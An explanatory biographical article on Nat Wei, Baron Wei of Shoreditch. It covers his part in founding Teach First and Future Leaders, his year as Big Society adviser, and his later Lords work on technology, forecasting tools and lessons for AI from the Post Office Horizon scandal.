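# Nat Wei, Baron Wei: Teach First, the Big Society and the House of Lords

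## Who Nat Wei is, and the education and social programmes he helped to found

Nathanael Ming-Yan Wei, Baron Wei of Shoreditch (born 19 January 1977), known as Nat, is a British social entrepreneur and a Conservative member of the House of Lords. Social entrepreneurs found or build organisations mainly to benefit society rather than to make a profit. The House of Lords is the unelected second chamber of the UK Parliament, and its members revise bills, question ministers and hold debates. Most are life peers, whose children cannot inherit their titles. Wei became a life peer in May 2010, aged 33, the same month David Cameron's new government made him an adviser. Before that, he spent eight years helping to start charities and training programmes, mostly in education.

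Wei, the son of two teachers from Hong Kong, grew up in Milton Keynes, a new town north-west of London. In the newspaper profile *The rising son*, Whitehead quotes Wei's account of the local state school, which drew many pupils from low-income families who had moved out of the old slums of east London. He was the only pupil in his year to go to Oxford, where he studied French and German. In 1999 he joined the management consultancy McKinsey & Company.

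UK Parliament's *Lord Wei*, the official list of his posts, lists him at McKinsey until 2002 and at the education charity Teach First from 2002 to 2005. He then worked briefly for Bridges Ventures, a social venture capital firm, which invests for social as well as financial returns. He next moved to the children's charity Absolute Return for Kids (ARK) and stayed until 2010. His time there overlapped with two ventures of his own, the Shaftesbury Partnership and Future Leaders, which trained head teachers. Parliament dates both the move to ARK and the start of the partnership to 2005, but some accounts give 2006.

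### Teach First and the word "co-founder"

Wei describes himself as a co-founder of Teach First, which recruits graduates to teach in schools in poor areas. But most accounts name Brett Wigdortz, whom Wei knew at McKinsey, as the only founder.

In 2001 two business coalitions, London First and Business in the Community, asked McKinsey what companies could do for London's struggling schools. According to Rauschenberger (2020), in *From Teach For America to Teach First*, the consultants concluded that the quality of teachers and school leadership mattered most. Brett Wigdortz, then 28 and a junior member of the team, thought London should copy Teach For America, which sends graduates of leading American universities to teach in poor schools for two years. Wendy Kopp had proposed that programme in her 1989 undergraduate thesis. *Brett Wigdortz*, a short biography from Teach For All, the international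 network that grew out of Teach For America and Teach First, credits him with the business plan. In February 2002 he took what he expected to be six months' leave to win support for it.

He had a lot of help. Rauschenberger (2016), in the doctoral thesis *Reconstructing the Emergence of Teach First*, traced the campaign through interviews with more than 50 people involved in Teach First or its American model. The thesis gives much of the credit to Rona Kiley, who ran London First's education work. Kiley usually made the first approach to supporters and kept up the relationship afterwards. Wigdortz sold the idea and worked on the plan, while McKinsey colleagues helped with costs, market research and publicity. Four foundations gave money, partly to press the government into doing the same. The main obstacle was the Teacher Training Agency, the public body that regulated the field, whose head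 considered the American model unnecessary and unworkable in England. The agency relented only when the organisers agreed to follow existing rules and train recruits through a university. Teach First launched in July 2002.

Rauschenberger interviewed Wei in August 2012 and lists him as a "more senior colleague" of Wigdortz at McKinsey and a member of the first Teach First staff. Rauschenberger describes another consultant, Paul Davies, in the same words, and lists Jo Owen, who mentored Wigdortz, as "called 'cofounder'". UK Parliament gives Wei's title as director, and Whitehead places him on the founding team. None of these descriptions sets out his duties, and it is unclear whether he was among the colleagues who helped with the business plan.

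The work of the first staff as a whole is better documented. The eleven of them had a year to find graduates, schools and a university. They included a former Teach For America teacher, recent graduates of Oxford and Imperial College, and recruiters who had hired for Goldman Sachs and Arthur Andersen. They scheduled twenty recruitment events at universities for October and November 2002. Finding someone to train the recruits was harder. Wigdortz told McInerney, in *Brett Wigdortz, founder, Teach First*, that only one organisation had bid for the contract, and that it offered to take only 50 trainees and teach them by video. Canterbury Christ Church University College eventually took on the training, with about five months left to design the course.

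McInerney does not mention Wei, but the omission is weak evidence because stories of lone founders leave people out, and Wei could easily be one of them. Rauschenberger found that Wigdortz had told the story so often, including in his 2012 memoir *Success Against the Odds*, that it had become fixed, with him and his business colleagues in the leading roles and the university academics who had backed the scheme barely mentioned. The memoir's blurb on World of Books goes further, saying that his employers laughed at him. Still, the idea was Wigdortz's, and the documented campaign for approval was chiefly his and Kiley's. What is known of Wei fits the description "member of the founding team", but he was a "co-founder" only in a loose sense that would also include Davies and probably several others.

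### How Teach First works, and how well

Teach First takes graduates and people changing careers. *The impact of the Teach First Training Programme on schools and pupils* (McLean and Worth, 2023) describes their selection and training. Applicants need good academic results, and assessors also test them for qualities such as leadership, resilience and humility. Successful applicants attend a five-week summer institute (six weeks in earlier years), then spend two years in a salaried job at a school that serves a disadvantaged area. They have a mentor in the school and visits from experienced teacher trainers. They qualify as teachers after the first year and gain a postgraduate diploma after the second.

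The charity then calls them "ambassadors". Some remain in teaching; others go into business, government or charities, where Teach First expects them to keep working against educational disadvantage. This second purpose explains the name and some of the hostility to it. Wigdortz took the idea partly from McKinsey's doctrine of a "war for talent", in which organisations compete for a small number of outstanding people. Rauschenberger notes that Teach First built management training and internships with its corporate sponsors into the programme from early on, which Teach For America had not done.

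The first cohort, in 2003, had 186 graduates in 43 London secondary schools, although Brookings' *Reflecting on Millions Learning*, which carries Teach First's own account of its growth, puts the intake at 182. The next two cohorts were about the same size. Wei helped to show that the model could work, but he had left by the time others began expanding it, starting with Manchester in 2006. A further £4 million from the government in 2010 helped the charity expand into primary schools and new regions, and by 2019 it was recruiting 1,735 trainees a year.

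Teach First commissioned the National Foundation for Educational Research, a research charity, to find out whether the programme helps pupils. McLean and Worth took schools that had hired their first Teach First trainee between 2012/13 and 2018/19, and matched them with schools that had never hired one but were similar in region, poverty, exam results and staffing problems. They compared results at GCSE (the exams that pupils in England sit at 16) in departments with a trainee and in similar departments without one, before and after the trainee arrived.

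Two years on, results in the Teach First departments were about 0.01 standard deviations higher. A gain of that size would move a pupil from the middle of the national range past roughly one in every 250 others. The difference was statistically significant from the second year to the fourth, but not afterwards.

Even this small figure is uncertain. In the three years before the trainees came, results in those departments had been falling relative to the others. If the fall would otherwise have continued, the trainees did more good than the estimate suggests. But McLean and Worth concede that one could also read the whole series as a slow rise with two odd years, in which case the trainees made no difference. They treat the result as suggestive of a benefit, which seems fair.

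They found no effect across whole schools on GCSE results, reading and mathematics at 11, or A levels, the exams taken at 18. Pupils in Teach First schools became somewhat more likely to go to university, but the share going had already been rising faster there than elsewhere. Hiring a trainee did not measurably reduce vacancies, staff turnover or spending on temporary teachers. According to Brookings, Teach First based its claim to have "proof that our approach works" on earlier studies, which had also found slight gains in attainment. Teach First may well raise attainment, but only very slightly.

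The evidence on careers is stronger. In earlier research reviewed by McLean and Worth, teachers from the 2008/09 to 2012/13 cohorts were seven times as likely as comparable teachers to reach a senior leadership post within six years. Once their two years were over, they were also twice as likely to work in a school that served a disadvantaged area. A study of exam results in placement schools can miss part of this benefit, because it would not capture the work of a trainee who becomes a deputy head at another disadvantaged school.

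But many leave teaching altogether. Leader magazine (2012) reported that 91 per cent of recruits finished their two years and that about 55 per cent of all participants since 2003 were still teaching. The 55 per cent figure is weighted towards later cohorts, which were larger and had had less time to leave. A separate comparison found that 40 per cent of recruits were still teaching after five years, compared with 62 to 70 per cent for two other training routes.

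This matters for the cost, because Teach First spends more on training each participant than other routes do. When McInerney put the expense to him, Wigdortz replied that head teachers keep coming back for more recruits. The figures partly support him. McLean and Worth found that 61 per cent of secondary schools took another trainee the year after their first, and 37 per cent took one in the sixth year. Among primary schools the shares were 29 and 15 per cent, though primaries are smaller and hire fewer teachers. Repeat hiring is also better evidence that schools find the trainees useful than that the public gets good value, since a school does not bear the full cost of the training.

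### Future Leaders

McKinsey's study had pointed to good teachers and good heads. Teach First dealt with teachers, and Future Leaders, which Wei helped to set up at ARK in 2006, dealt with heads.

It looked for promising teachers who could run urban secondary schools in difficult circumstances. Recruits spent a training year on the leadership team of such a school, under an experienced head, and then moved into senior posts, aiming to become heads within a few years. Like Teach First, it selected candidates rigorously, trained them on the job, placed them in schools that struggled to hire, and kept them in touch with one another afterwards. The main difference was that its recruits already knew how to teach.

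Wei has a better claim to be called the founder of this programme. UK Parliament lists him as "Chief Executive and Founder" for 2006 to 2007, so he ran the programme as well as helping to devise it. But he worked within an established charity, and he was in charge for only about a year, so its later results are mostly due to his successors.

Future Leaders continued under other names long after his involvement ended. In 2016 it merged with Teaching Leaders, a charity that trained heads of department and other middle managers in schools, to form Ambition School Leadership. That organisation merged with the Institute for Teaching in 2019 and became Ambition Institute, which trains teachers and school leaders across England.

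### The Shaftesbury Partnership and The Challenge

Wei moved from starting single programmes to running a firm, the Shaftesbury Partnership, that would start many. Its name recalls the seventh Earl of Shaftesbury, the Victorian politician who campaigned for shorter factory hours and free schools for destitute children. Wei told Whitehead that he loved setting up new social ventures, "particularly ones that scale", and that the Victorian reformers had inspired him.

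A venture scales, in this sense, if it can grow far beyond its first site without depending on the people who invented it. A youth programme with a fixed timetable, a training manual and a known price per place might scale, unlike a good club that depends on one gifted organiser, because other people can run it elsewhere and a government or company can pay for more of it. The partnership looked for such designs in housing, health care and unemployment. By Wei's own rough count, he had been involved in some 15 start-ups by about 2013, of which eight to ten had scaled to some degree. That is a high success rate for new organisations, but it relies on his own judgement of which ones had scaled.

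The Victorian comparison is also imperfect because Shaftesbury's largest successes were Acts of Parliament, which limited factory hours and barred women and young children from working underground in mines. As laws, they applied across the whole country. A charity cannot make law and must find funding for each new place it offers, which for a national programme usually comes from the state. Teach First had received heavy public funding from the start.

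In 2011 the partnership piloted NurseFirst with Johnson & Johnson, the Queen's Nursing Institute and Buckinghamshire New University. The programme applied the approach to health care by training clinicians to develop and lead new services in the community. A 2013 report on the pilot described gains in the first group's confidence, leadership and ability to innovate. It also put the savings at £1.2 million over three years, but this was a forecast drawn from the business plans of the participants, who had the most reason to be optimistic.

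The Challenge is the clearest example of the benefits and harms that scaling could bring. Wei co-founded the charity behind it, The Challenge Network, through the partnership. He was again one of several founders. SPX Ventures' *Patrick Shine*, a profile on the partnership's own site, names Shine, a partner since 2008, as the charity's founding chair. The two-month programme brought together teenagers from different backgrounds, took them away from home for team activities and then had them plan and carry out a project in their own area. The theory was that young people who would never otherwise meet come to trust one another by doing something demanding together, and that some of them get into the habit of helping out locally.

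In 2009 the charity set out to test the idea of a National Citizen Service, a youth scheme that Cameron's Conservatives wanted to create. Both the Labour government and the opposition took a strong interest. Wei and his partners had designed The Challenge Network to expand, and it became the national scheme's leading provider once the Conservatives were in office and the scheme was running.

It also left the charity dependent on one customer. In 2019 the National Citizen Service Trust, the public body that by then ran the scheme and chose its providers, stopped contracting with The Challenge. The charity went into administration that November. Brett Wigdortz chaired the trust at the time.

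## The Big Society and Wei's year as government adviser

The Big Society was David Cameron's programme for moving power and tasks from central government to citizens, charities and local groups. Wei joined it as a government adviser on 18 May 2010, a week after Cameron became prime minister of a coalition of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats. He stayed for just over a year.

Cameron's *Big Society Speech* (2010) divided the programme into three strands. "Social action" meant more volunteering and charitable giving. "Public service reform" meant giving professionals more freedom and letting charities, social enterprises and private companies run public services. "Community empowerment" meant giving neighbourhoods more control over matters such as planning, parks and libraries. The government would help by moving decisions to lower levels, publishing data and finding new money for social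 organisations.

Volunteering was therefore only part of the Big Society. Someone who helps out at the council's library is volunteering, but residents who take over the library also decide how to run it. Privatisation overlaps with the second strand, since companies could compete for the same contracts, but a new contractor does not in itself give local people any control. Spending cuts are also separate, because a government can cut budgets without giving up any power. Cameron's government was cutting budgets while it promised to hand over power, and many people thought the two were the same policy.

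Steve Hilton, Cameron's adviser, did most to develop the Big Society. The idea owed much to the "civic conservatism" of the Conservative politician David Willetts. Hoskin's *The Big Society in 1997* traces civic conservatism to a 1994 pamphlet. Cameron launched the Big Society in a lecture on 10 November 2009, which a later academic retrospective, *The Big Society*, treats as his attempt to give the party a distinctive social policy. The *Conservative manifesto 2010* then promised a change "from big government to Big Society".

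Wei came to the Big Society through the idea of social capital, the relationships and trust that people can draw on for help. In his first speech in the Lords, *Social Policy Debate*, Wei (2010) said that escaping poverty took more than money, and that teachers and mentors had lent him their social capital when he was at school. In an interview with Brecknell (2010) for the magazine Civil Service World, he argued that public bodies should treat social capital as a result worth paying for, because it improves health and reduces crime and unemployment. On that view, a neighbourhood group can be worth having even if the council could do the same job just as cheaply.

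He also compared the Big Society to a coral reef. Core public services, which protect the vulnerable, were the seabed. The many organisations providing services were the coral, and local citizens' groups were the fish.

### The argument and its critics

The programme depended on three claims: that local groups can do some things better than central government, that organisers and finance can create such groups where there are none, and that the state can then step back without weakening them.

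Wei's best example of a successful local group came from King's Cross in London. In *Local Communities* (2010), a Lords speech that July, he described how William Perrin and his neighbours had tackled fly-tipping, exploding cars and a crack dealer who lived in a caravan outside Perrin's house. When the paperwork became too much, Perrin set up a website to share it. After four years the site had 900 articles, the neighbours had won many local campaigns, and Perrin had started a social enterprise to help other places do the same. The neighbours knew their street far better than any official in Whitehall could, but they still needed the state to do its part, and they used the site to expose public bodies that were not responding.

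Critics complained that the government was vague about which jobs it wanted local groups to do, though few denied that such groups could be useful. Wei had put "unclear goals" first in his list of risks, and he told civil servants that the Big Society was a brand with very few products so far. In a debate a year after the launch, Lord Greaves, a Liberal Democrat, explained that he had originally asked for the debate to find out how community organisers would work (Hansard, 2011).

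Cameron (2011), in *PM's speech on Big Society*, replied that there was no single policy because the idea covered "a whole stream of things". Daniel Korski made a similar defence in The Spectator, calling the Big Society a way of thinking about the country that many policies might produce. That is a reasonable description, but it gives no way to tell whether the programme is working. The UK Parliament's *Big Society doesn't do enough to help the 'little society'* (2011) reports that a committee of MPs found no clear plan after 18 months and a lot of confusion among the public and service providers. The committee wanted a single minister in charge and a test of what each new policy would do for social capital. Cameron stopped using the phrase in public after 2013.

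It was harder to show that government could create groups where none existed. Wei admitted that deprived areas might lack the capacity to use their new powers, and told Brecknell that much of his work concerned communities not yet able to apply for support on paper. He suggested trusting such a neighbourhood with a very small sum, letting it show online how it spent the money, and then giving it more. The government also planned community organisers, grants for poor areas and the Big Society Bank.

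Critics doubted that this could make up for differences in free time, money and confidence. *Responsibility and the Big Society*, a sociological study of Cameron's 2009 lecture, argues that he asked for different kinds of responsibility from working-class communities and the middle class. The later evidence mostly supports the critics. The think tank Civil Exchange published its final audit of the Big Society in January 2015, and found no noticeable upsurge in volunteering and that social action was concentrated in the wealthiest places. Cameron answered this sort of criticism by saying that the public sector had already failed the poorest areas, and that some projects there had worked. Both may be true, but a few successes do not show that the approach works wherever groups are missing.

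Spending cuts were the biggest difficulty. At the launch, Cameron and Clegg presented the programme as active help for charities, and Cameron denied having any "naive belief that the Big Society just springs up" when the state spends less (*PM and Deputy PM's speeches at Big Society launch*, 2010). But charities were losing grants, and David Lewis warned on a London School of Economics blog that the government might burden them with responsibilities they could not meet.

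Wei answered in another Lords speech in October 2010, *Charitable Sector* (2010). He accepted that cuts might do irreversible damage to some charities, but he blamed the previous government for making them dependent on public money. He denied that the Big Society was "a veil for cuts", arguing that the approach was older than the recession. He had already criticised councils that cut grants to effective social enterprises because this was easier than cutting their own staff.

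Cameron added that any prime minister would have had to make cuts and that 75 per cent of charities received no government money. For those that did, there was a £100 million Transition Fund and the chance to win contracts, including about £700 million of work helping unemployed people into jobs. He said that councils could choose to protect charities but that he could not order them to.

These replies defend the government's motives better than they defend the effects of its cuts. If the idea came before the recession, ministers did not invent it to excuse the cuts, though a Cabinet Office presentation, *Charities through change*, conceded that saving money was "certainly essential". The 75 per cent figure is a share of organisations, so it does not show how much of the sector's work the other quarter did. A report in May 2012 put the cuts in government funding to the voluntary sector at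 £3.3 billion between 2012 and 2015, or 33 times the Transition Fund. The MPs' committee feared that big contractors and the largest charities would keep winning the contracts. Wei's own comparison with a coral reef suggests the problem, because in it public services are the seabed on which the coral and fish depend.

### The adviser's post

The official announcement, *Nat Wei appointed as Big Society adviser*, gave Wei an unpaid post in the Office for Civil Society, part of the Cabinet Office. Cameron announced Wei's peerage the same day. Wei worked with the ministers Francis Maude and Nick Hurd. He told Brecknell that he promoted the Big Society across government, helped the office to strengthen local groups and kept in touch with outside partners.

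Wei had no department to run and only a small staff, which Maude later told Parliament was three officials. According to Civil Service World, it was civil servants who had to make sense of the idea and build the structures to deliver it. Cameron insisted in July 2010 that "We have not hired a Czar", but newspapers called Wei the "Big Society tsar", which made him sound more powerful than he was.

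Curtis (2011), in *‘Big society’ tsar Lord Wei leaves post after less than a year*, reported that Wei had found out only at the last minute that the job was unpaid. The government was trying to reduce the number of paid advisers. To avoid conflicts of interest, he also had to leave his charity roles, including executive chair of the Big Society Network, which he had helped to set up to promote the idea outside government. The network received about £2 million from the National Lottery and public bodies over its first four years. In 2014, four years after Wei gave up the chair, the National Audit Office, which checks public spending, criticised how funders had awarded the money and how the network had used it. The network went into administration the same year.

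Accounts of his hours differ, partly because he worked more than he had agreed to. Civil Society's *Lord Wei to cut back working hours in Big Society role* (2011) gives his contract as two days a week. By the start of February 2011 he was reportedly working three, and The Guardian reported that he would go back to two so that he could see his family and earn money. The Cabinet Office said his agreed hours had not changed and that he was only giving up overtime. Some later accounts say one day a week, but reports from the time suggest that he had agreed to two and often worked three.

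Critics seized on the story because Wei was promoting volunteering but seemed unable to afford to volunteer himself. The New Statesman asked whether the Big Society was feasible in a country with some of the longest working hours in Europe. The following week Wei suggested on his blog that councils invite middle and senior staff to work three or four days a week and get involved in their communities. The Independent reported Labour's response that Conservative ministers "did not live in the real world".

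Some of the mockery was unfair. The RSA's *A partial defence of Lord Wei* (2011) attributed part of it to a national love of "cutting people down to size" and argued that more free time alone does not lead to more volunteering. Two or three days a week is also far more than most volunteers give. But Wei had no private income, and his experience supports the worry about unequal time and money, since people who need to earn a living cannot do this much unpaid public work for long.

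### Resignation

On 11 May 2011 Wei was still defending the programme in the Lords. In *The Big Society* (2011), his speech in Greaves's debate, he said people might be less willing to get involved if the subject became more political, and he accused Labour of risking this by "bashing the big society".

He announced his resignation on 24 May, the day after Cameron gave a speech that many saw as the programme's fourth relaunch. In the official statement, *Lord Wei stands down* (2011), he said that he wanted to get out into communities and help move power and resources to them from the centre, but did not mention money or hours. Cameron said that Wei had "worked incredibly hard over two years" and played "an important role in delivering" Community Organisers, National Citizen Service and the Big Society Bank. Wei had held the post for a year and six days, so the two years presumably include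 work before the election.

The Cabinet Office abolished the post, saying Wei had finished developing the policy, and passed responsibility to the Downing Street policy unit. In BBC News' *PM's Big Society tsar stands down*, Labour's Tessa Jowell said the programme was "descending into farce" and that nobody in government was now responsible for it. Peter Kyle, acting head of Acevo, which represents charity chief executives, wanted Wei to leave the Lords as well.

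Wei's new role at the Community Foundation Network, which promoted local philanthropy, was probably also unpaid, as Civil Society's *Lord Wei quits as Big Society adviser* (2011) reported. The New Statesman reported that he had left for paid work, but its account is less detailed. The network expected him to lead a campaign to get more people giving and fundraising in their own areas. That September, Wei wrote in *Long reads* about Give Shoreditch, a fundraising effort for charities near his home.

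The three schemes in Cameron's tribute were already in *Government puts Big Society at heart of public sector reform*, the programme that ministers published on the day they appointed Wei, and were mostly not his inventions. He helped to develop the policies and explained them to officials, charities and peers, while ministers and civil servants controlled the budgets and contracts. He had most to do with National Citizen Service, because The Challenge had tested the idea before the election.

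### Community Organisers

Community organisers find out what residents want to change and help them form groups to do it. Before the election, Cameron promised to train 5,000 organisers. Wei told Brecknell that organisers should get vocal people to listen and encourage the "silent majority" to take part. He said the government would not fund the organisers, because they needed to be independent. Social enterprises could support them, or they could take jobs with schools or churches.

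The government did eventually pay. In 2011 it gave Locality, a network of community organisations, the contract to train 500 full-time organisers and 4,500 part-time volunteers. Each full-time organiser received a bursary of about £20,000 for a year and then had to find their own funding, much as Wei had described.

The target of 5,000 counted the people trained, which is a poor guide to what they achieved. The number of their groups that survived after the organisers left would be a more useful measure. Civil Exchange's audit suggests that the organisers did not transform volunteering nationally, but a few thousand mostly part-time organisers could have done a lot of good locally without affecting the national figures. Locality's contract ended in 2015, and a membership organisation, also called Community Organisers, took over the training.

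### National Citizen Service

National Citizen Service, a scheme for 16-year-olds, followed the same pattern as The Challenge. According to *Nat Wei* (Rentoul, 2010), an interview from the week of Wei's appointment, the teenagers would spend a fortnight away from home, a week back at home, and 50 hours working on a local project that they had first pitched to community leaders. Cameron had first proposed the scheme five years earlier. After the pilot, the Conservatives decided to make it voluntary.

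The Challenge had offered 150 places in 2009 and had 500 for the summer of 2010. Wei wanted 300,000 within five years and places for nearly all 650,000 teenagers in the age group within eight. He thought that once enough of them took part, skipping the Challenge would feel like missing the prom. He accepted that the expansion might cost £1 billion a year, but compared it to founding the National Health Service and argued that neglecting alienated teenagers had costs too.

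The scheme never became that common. About 30,000 teenagers were taking part by 2013 and 93,000 in 2016, when the National Audit Office put the cost at £1,863 each. At that price, places for all 650,000 would have cost about £1.2 billion a year, so Wei had the cost roughly right but was far too optimistic about how many teenagers would take part. His comparison with the health service may have misled him, because sick people already want treatment, while this scheme had to persuade teenagers to give up part of their summer.

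Evaluations that compared participants with similar teenagers found short-term gains, including in confidence, but the National Audit Office thought it too early to say whether the gains would last. Parliament gave the scheme a permanent legal basis in 2017. In November 2024 the Labour government announced that it would close the scheme, which ended in March 2025.

### The Big Society Bank

The Big Society Bank was a wholesaler that would put money into specialist funds and lenders, which would then invest in charities and social enterprises. Under a law that the previous Labour government had passed in 2008, the money would come partly from dormant accounts, which customers had left untouched for years. Cameron promised the bank all the dormant money allocated to England, and the main high street banks agreed to add £200 million.

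Investors expect their money back, so this kind of finance suits organisations that earn an income. A charity that runs services under contract can repay a loan, but a free club for lonely pensioners usually cannot. Wei pointed to social impact bonds as one way round this. Investors in the first bond, launched in March 2010, paid for work with men leaving Peterborough Prison. The government would pay the investors a share of the savings if reoffending fell by at least 7.5 per cent. Such bonds can work where officials can measure a result and put a price on it, which is much harder for the friendships and trust that Wei wanted government to value.

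The bank opened in April 2012 as Big Society Capital, after delays over European Union approval. The MPs' committee said these delays were adding to charities' shortage of money. In 2022 an independent commission chaired by Lord Adebowale concluded that social investment was still failing many social enterprises, particularly those led by Black people. The organisation changed its name to Better Society Capital in 2024 and continues to invest.

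## From the peerage to technology and AI

David Cameron announced Wei's peerage on 18 May 2010, the day Wei started as Big Society adviser. Wei became Baron Wei, of Shoreditch in the London Borough of Hackney, on 28 May and took his seat on 3 June. At 33 he was the youngest member of the House of Lords, and remained so until 2016. He was also its third member of Chinese origin and the first born in Britain. He gave his first speech, on poverty and social capital, later that month.

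Wei's job as an adviser ended after a year, but his peerage was for life, and he has since been a backbencher, a member with no government or party post. Backbench peers can take part in debates, ask questions, work on bills and sit on committees that investigate a subject and publish a report. They cannot spend public money or give orders to a department, and they need a majority of those voting to change a bill. The elected House of Commons can reject that change, and it can pass most bills without the Lords' agreement after about a year. So a backbencher's influence depends mostly on persuading ministers. Most backbench peers can claim an allowance for the days they attend but get no salary, and many have other jobs.

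UK Parliament had recorded 1,204 votes by Wei up to October 2026, but his speeches cover fewer subjects. His main cause in recent years has been home education. His own family home-educates, and he proposed an ombudsman for home educators in 2022 and has opposed Labour's plans for more council oversight. He also worked on trade with China, including a report for Manchester in 2012, but cut this back before 2020 as relations worsened. He later helped to found a committee that supports migrants from Hong Kong.

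### Venture capital and science policy

Wei calls himself a "technology expert" in *About*, the biography on his website, and traces this to McKinsey, where he specialised in technology. His outside work since then has mostly been in investment and property. UK Parliament lists him as an adviser to the investment firm Future Planet Capital from 2018, the supply-chain technology company Sweetbridge from 2020, and the start-up Dot Investing from 2021. He has also advised property companies and chaired a consultancy's strategy board. These jobs suggest that he knows how technology firms raise money and find customers, but they are weaker evidence of technical expertise in AI.

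Wei also published two "Wei Forward" reports on impact investing, in which investors seek a social or environmental result as well as a financial return. He considered how the government could encourage pension funds, insurers and state-owned investment funds to put more money into venture capital. He had faced a similar problem at the Shaftesbury Partnership, which needed large funders to help small ventures grow. Many of his recommendations resembled the Edinburgh Reforms, changes to financial regulation that the government announced in December 2022. But many people in finance wanted similar changes, so the resemblance does not show that ministers took the ideas from him.

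He has declared that his work gives him an interest in some of the policies he speaks about. In July 2021, when the Lords debated rules requiring care home staff to be vaccinated, he told the House that Future Planet Capital had a stake in Vaccitech, the start-up behind the original research for the AstraZeneca vaccine (Parallel Parliament, 2021). He mentioned Future Planet Capital again in a speech on energy storage in January 2025.

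Wei sat on the Lords Science and Technology Committee from 12 May 2022 to 30 January 2025, according to Parallel Parliament, although some biographies still list him as a member. He had earlier spent three years on a committee dealing with the European Union's internal market. The science committee gave him his clearest opportunities to talk about AI in Parliament.

One of these was a debate on the committee's report about making Britain a "science and technology superpower", which Parallel Parliament (2023) dates to 7 June 2023. In *Science and Technology Superpower*, Wei (2023) argued that Britain had too small a home market and too little capital to lead in everything, and so had to "pick our battles". His list of priorities was still broad. AI and machine learning came first, and it also included satellites, financial technology, nuclear power, renewables, batteries, precision medicine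 and the life sciences.

Wei proposed that the government attract foreign capital and match it with British investment, buy new technology more intelligently, and make more use of regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision with some of the usual rules relaxed. A company can find out whether its product works before paying the full cost of compliance, and the regulator can see what goes wrong while there are still few customers. Wei asked the minister how the government was building on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought and helped to develop Covid vaccines very quickly.

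Sandboxes later became government policy. In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026), the minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra described a planned bill that would let ministers set them up across the economy. The Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones worried that a successful trial could lead the government to disapply the law permanently. Wei did not address this objection in his speech. It is a fair objection to a loosely designed sandbox, because a trial with a few hundred closely watched customers may not reveal the harms that appear when millions use the product unsupervised.

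On 5 November 2024, Wei asked the science and technology secretary, Peter Kyle, whether the new Labour government planned to replace the £1.3 billion of technology and AI projects it had cancelled, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh. In the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2024), Kyle replied that the previous government had never set aside the money, so there had been nothing to cut. He promised a fully funded plan once he knew what computing power the country needed. The following June, the government announced up to £750 million for a new Edinburgh supercomputer. The gap Wei raised was real, but universities and technology companies had also been complaining about it.

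Wei then asked whether Kyle would press the Home Office for more visas for scientists, since the committee had written to the previous government several times about the cost. Kyle answered that Britain had issued about 8,000 visas for exceptional talent in the year to June 2024, 16 per cent more than the year before, and doubted that the cost was putting people off. The committee's chair, Baroness Brown, told him that universities and small companies were saying it was. Kyle's figures could not settle the matter, because the number of visas issued does not show how many people the fee deterred.

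### Forecasting and simulation in government

Wei's interest in AI as a tool for government goes back at least to 8 December 2021, when the Lords held a debate, called by the Senior Deputy Speaker, on how the House runs its own affairs. In *Speeches*, Wei declared that the Shaftesbury Partnership was exploring some of the governance tools he was about to discuss, which included AI-assisted "swarm" prediction, a way of combining the judgements of a group.

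In the best-known version of the technique, people all pull a shared on-screen marker at the same time, each towards the answer they favour. Software uses their movements to estimate how strongly each person holds a view, and the group settles on an answer within a minute or so. This can reveal doubts that a show of hands would hide. The technique works best on questions whose answers can be checked later, such as whether a building project will finish on time, and is less useful when members disagree about whether they want the building.

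Wei has also supported prediction markets, which do a similar job through betting. Suppose a contract pays £1 if a new government computer system opens by its deadline. If the contract trades at 30p, the implied chance of that is roughly 30 per cent, and ministers may learn of trouble from a sudden drop in price before they see it in the official progress report. But few people may want to bet on an obscure project, and those who know most about it may be the officials who can delay it.

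A third interest is agent-based modelling, which simulates people or firms that follow simple rules. These "agents" are not the AI agents that carry out tasks on a computer. A modeller might give a thousand simulated people the same amount of money, let them trade at random, and watch a few end up with most of it. The modeller can then add a tax or a benefit and run the simulation again. In a post listed in *Posts by Lord Wei of Shoreditch*, Wei recommended the method for finding remedies for inequality. It lets researchers see how individual decisions produce a national pattern, which they can't see from averages. But different trading rules can give different results, so ministers would still need evidence that real people behave like the simulated ones.

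### The Post Office scandal and AI in use

Wei's fullest statement on AI is *The Fujitsu Scandal*, an essay about the Post Office scandal that he published in the winter of 2023–24. Horizon, the accounting software that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office, falsely showed money missing from branches. The Post Office trusted the software and prosecuted hundreds of the people who ran the branches. Horizon did not use AI, but Wei treated the case as a warning of what could happen as officials hand more decisions to AI.

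He began with how the government buys technology. He argued that officials prefer large contractors because they seem safer, but that size can hide complexity and lead to sudden failure. A former senior civil servant told him he had stopped meeting start-ups, however good their products, because they so rarely got through procurement. Wei wanted small suppliers to have time to build and test replacements before the existing systems failed. He pointed to Estonia, where small companies have built much of the government's technology.

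This is close to his argument for the Big Society, with start-ups in place of neighbourhood groups. It has some support: Lord Drayson told the 2024 committee session that about half of government technology spending goes on old systems. But a small supplier can also go bankrupt or produce faulty software, and Wei, who advises start-ups, has a professional interest in opening the market to them. A long trial would help with faults that appear during the trial, but less with rare errors that appear only once thousands of branches are using a system.

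Wei also blamed the Post Office's power to prosecute, which he thought it had been given to speed up fraud cases. The Post Office needed no special power, because any person or company in England and Wales can bring a private prosecution. His broader complaint still holds, because the organisation that claimed to have lost the money also investigated the suspects and decided whom to prosecute, and it had a strong interest in trusting its own computer system.

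His most interesting proposal was to build "common law principles" into software. He meant that a system should presume people innocent, let them appeal and give them human support, which he compared to a jury of their peers. Suppose a benefits system flags a claimant for fraud. Under Wei's principles, the flag would start an inquiry but would not by itself stop payments. The claimant could see the evidence, get independent help and appeal to an official who could overrule the computer. Wei did not go into this much detail, and each step would cost money and slow action against real fraud. Still, a government that saves money by automating decisions could spend some of it on correcting mistakes.

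"Common law" is an awkward name for these principles, however. Judges build up common law through their decisions, and when the Post Office was prosecuting its branch managers, common law included a presumption that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. This made Horizon's errors harder to challenge. Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a former Lord Chief Justice, said in the June 2026 debate that common law was not enough on its own and called for a single set of principles for AI, preferably with one regulator. Wei shares some of those aims in his essay, but he did not ask for a regulator or an AI law. He wanted designers to prevent the harm, and complained that laws often "mop up" after software has ruined lives.

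He also wanted more experts who could examine a system's data forensically and speak up for people wrongly accused on the basis of that data. He worried about "digital twins", records that represent something in the real world, as Horizon's accounts represented the cash in a branch. If nobody checks the record against the cash, an error can look like theft. AI makes these experts more necessary but their job harder. An investigator with access to Horizon's code and logs could trace a false shortfall to a particular bug, but may have no reliable way to find out why a large AI model flagged someone.

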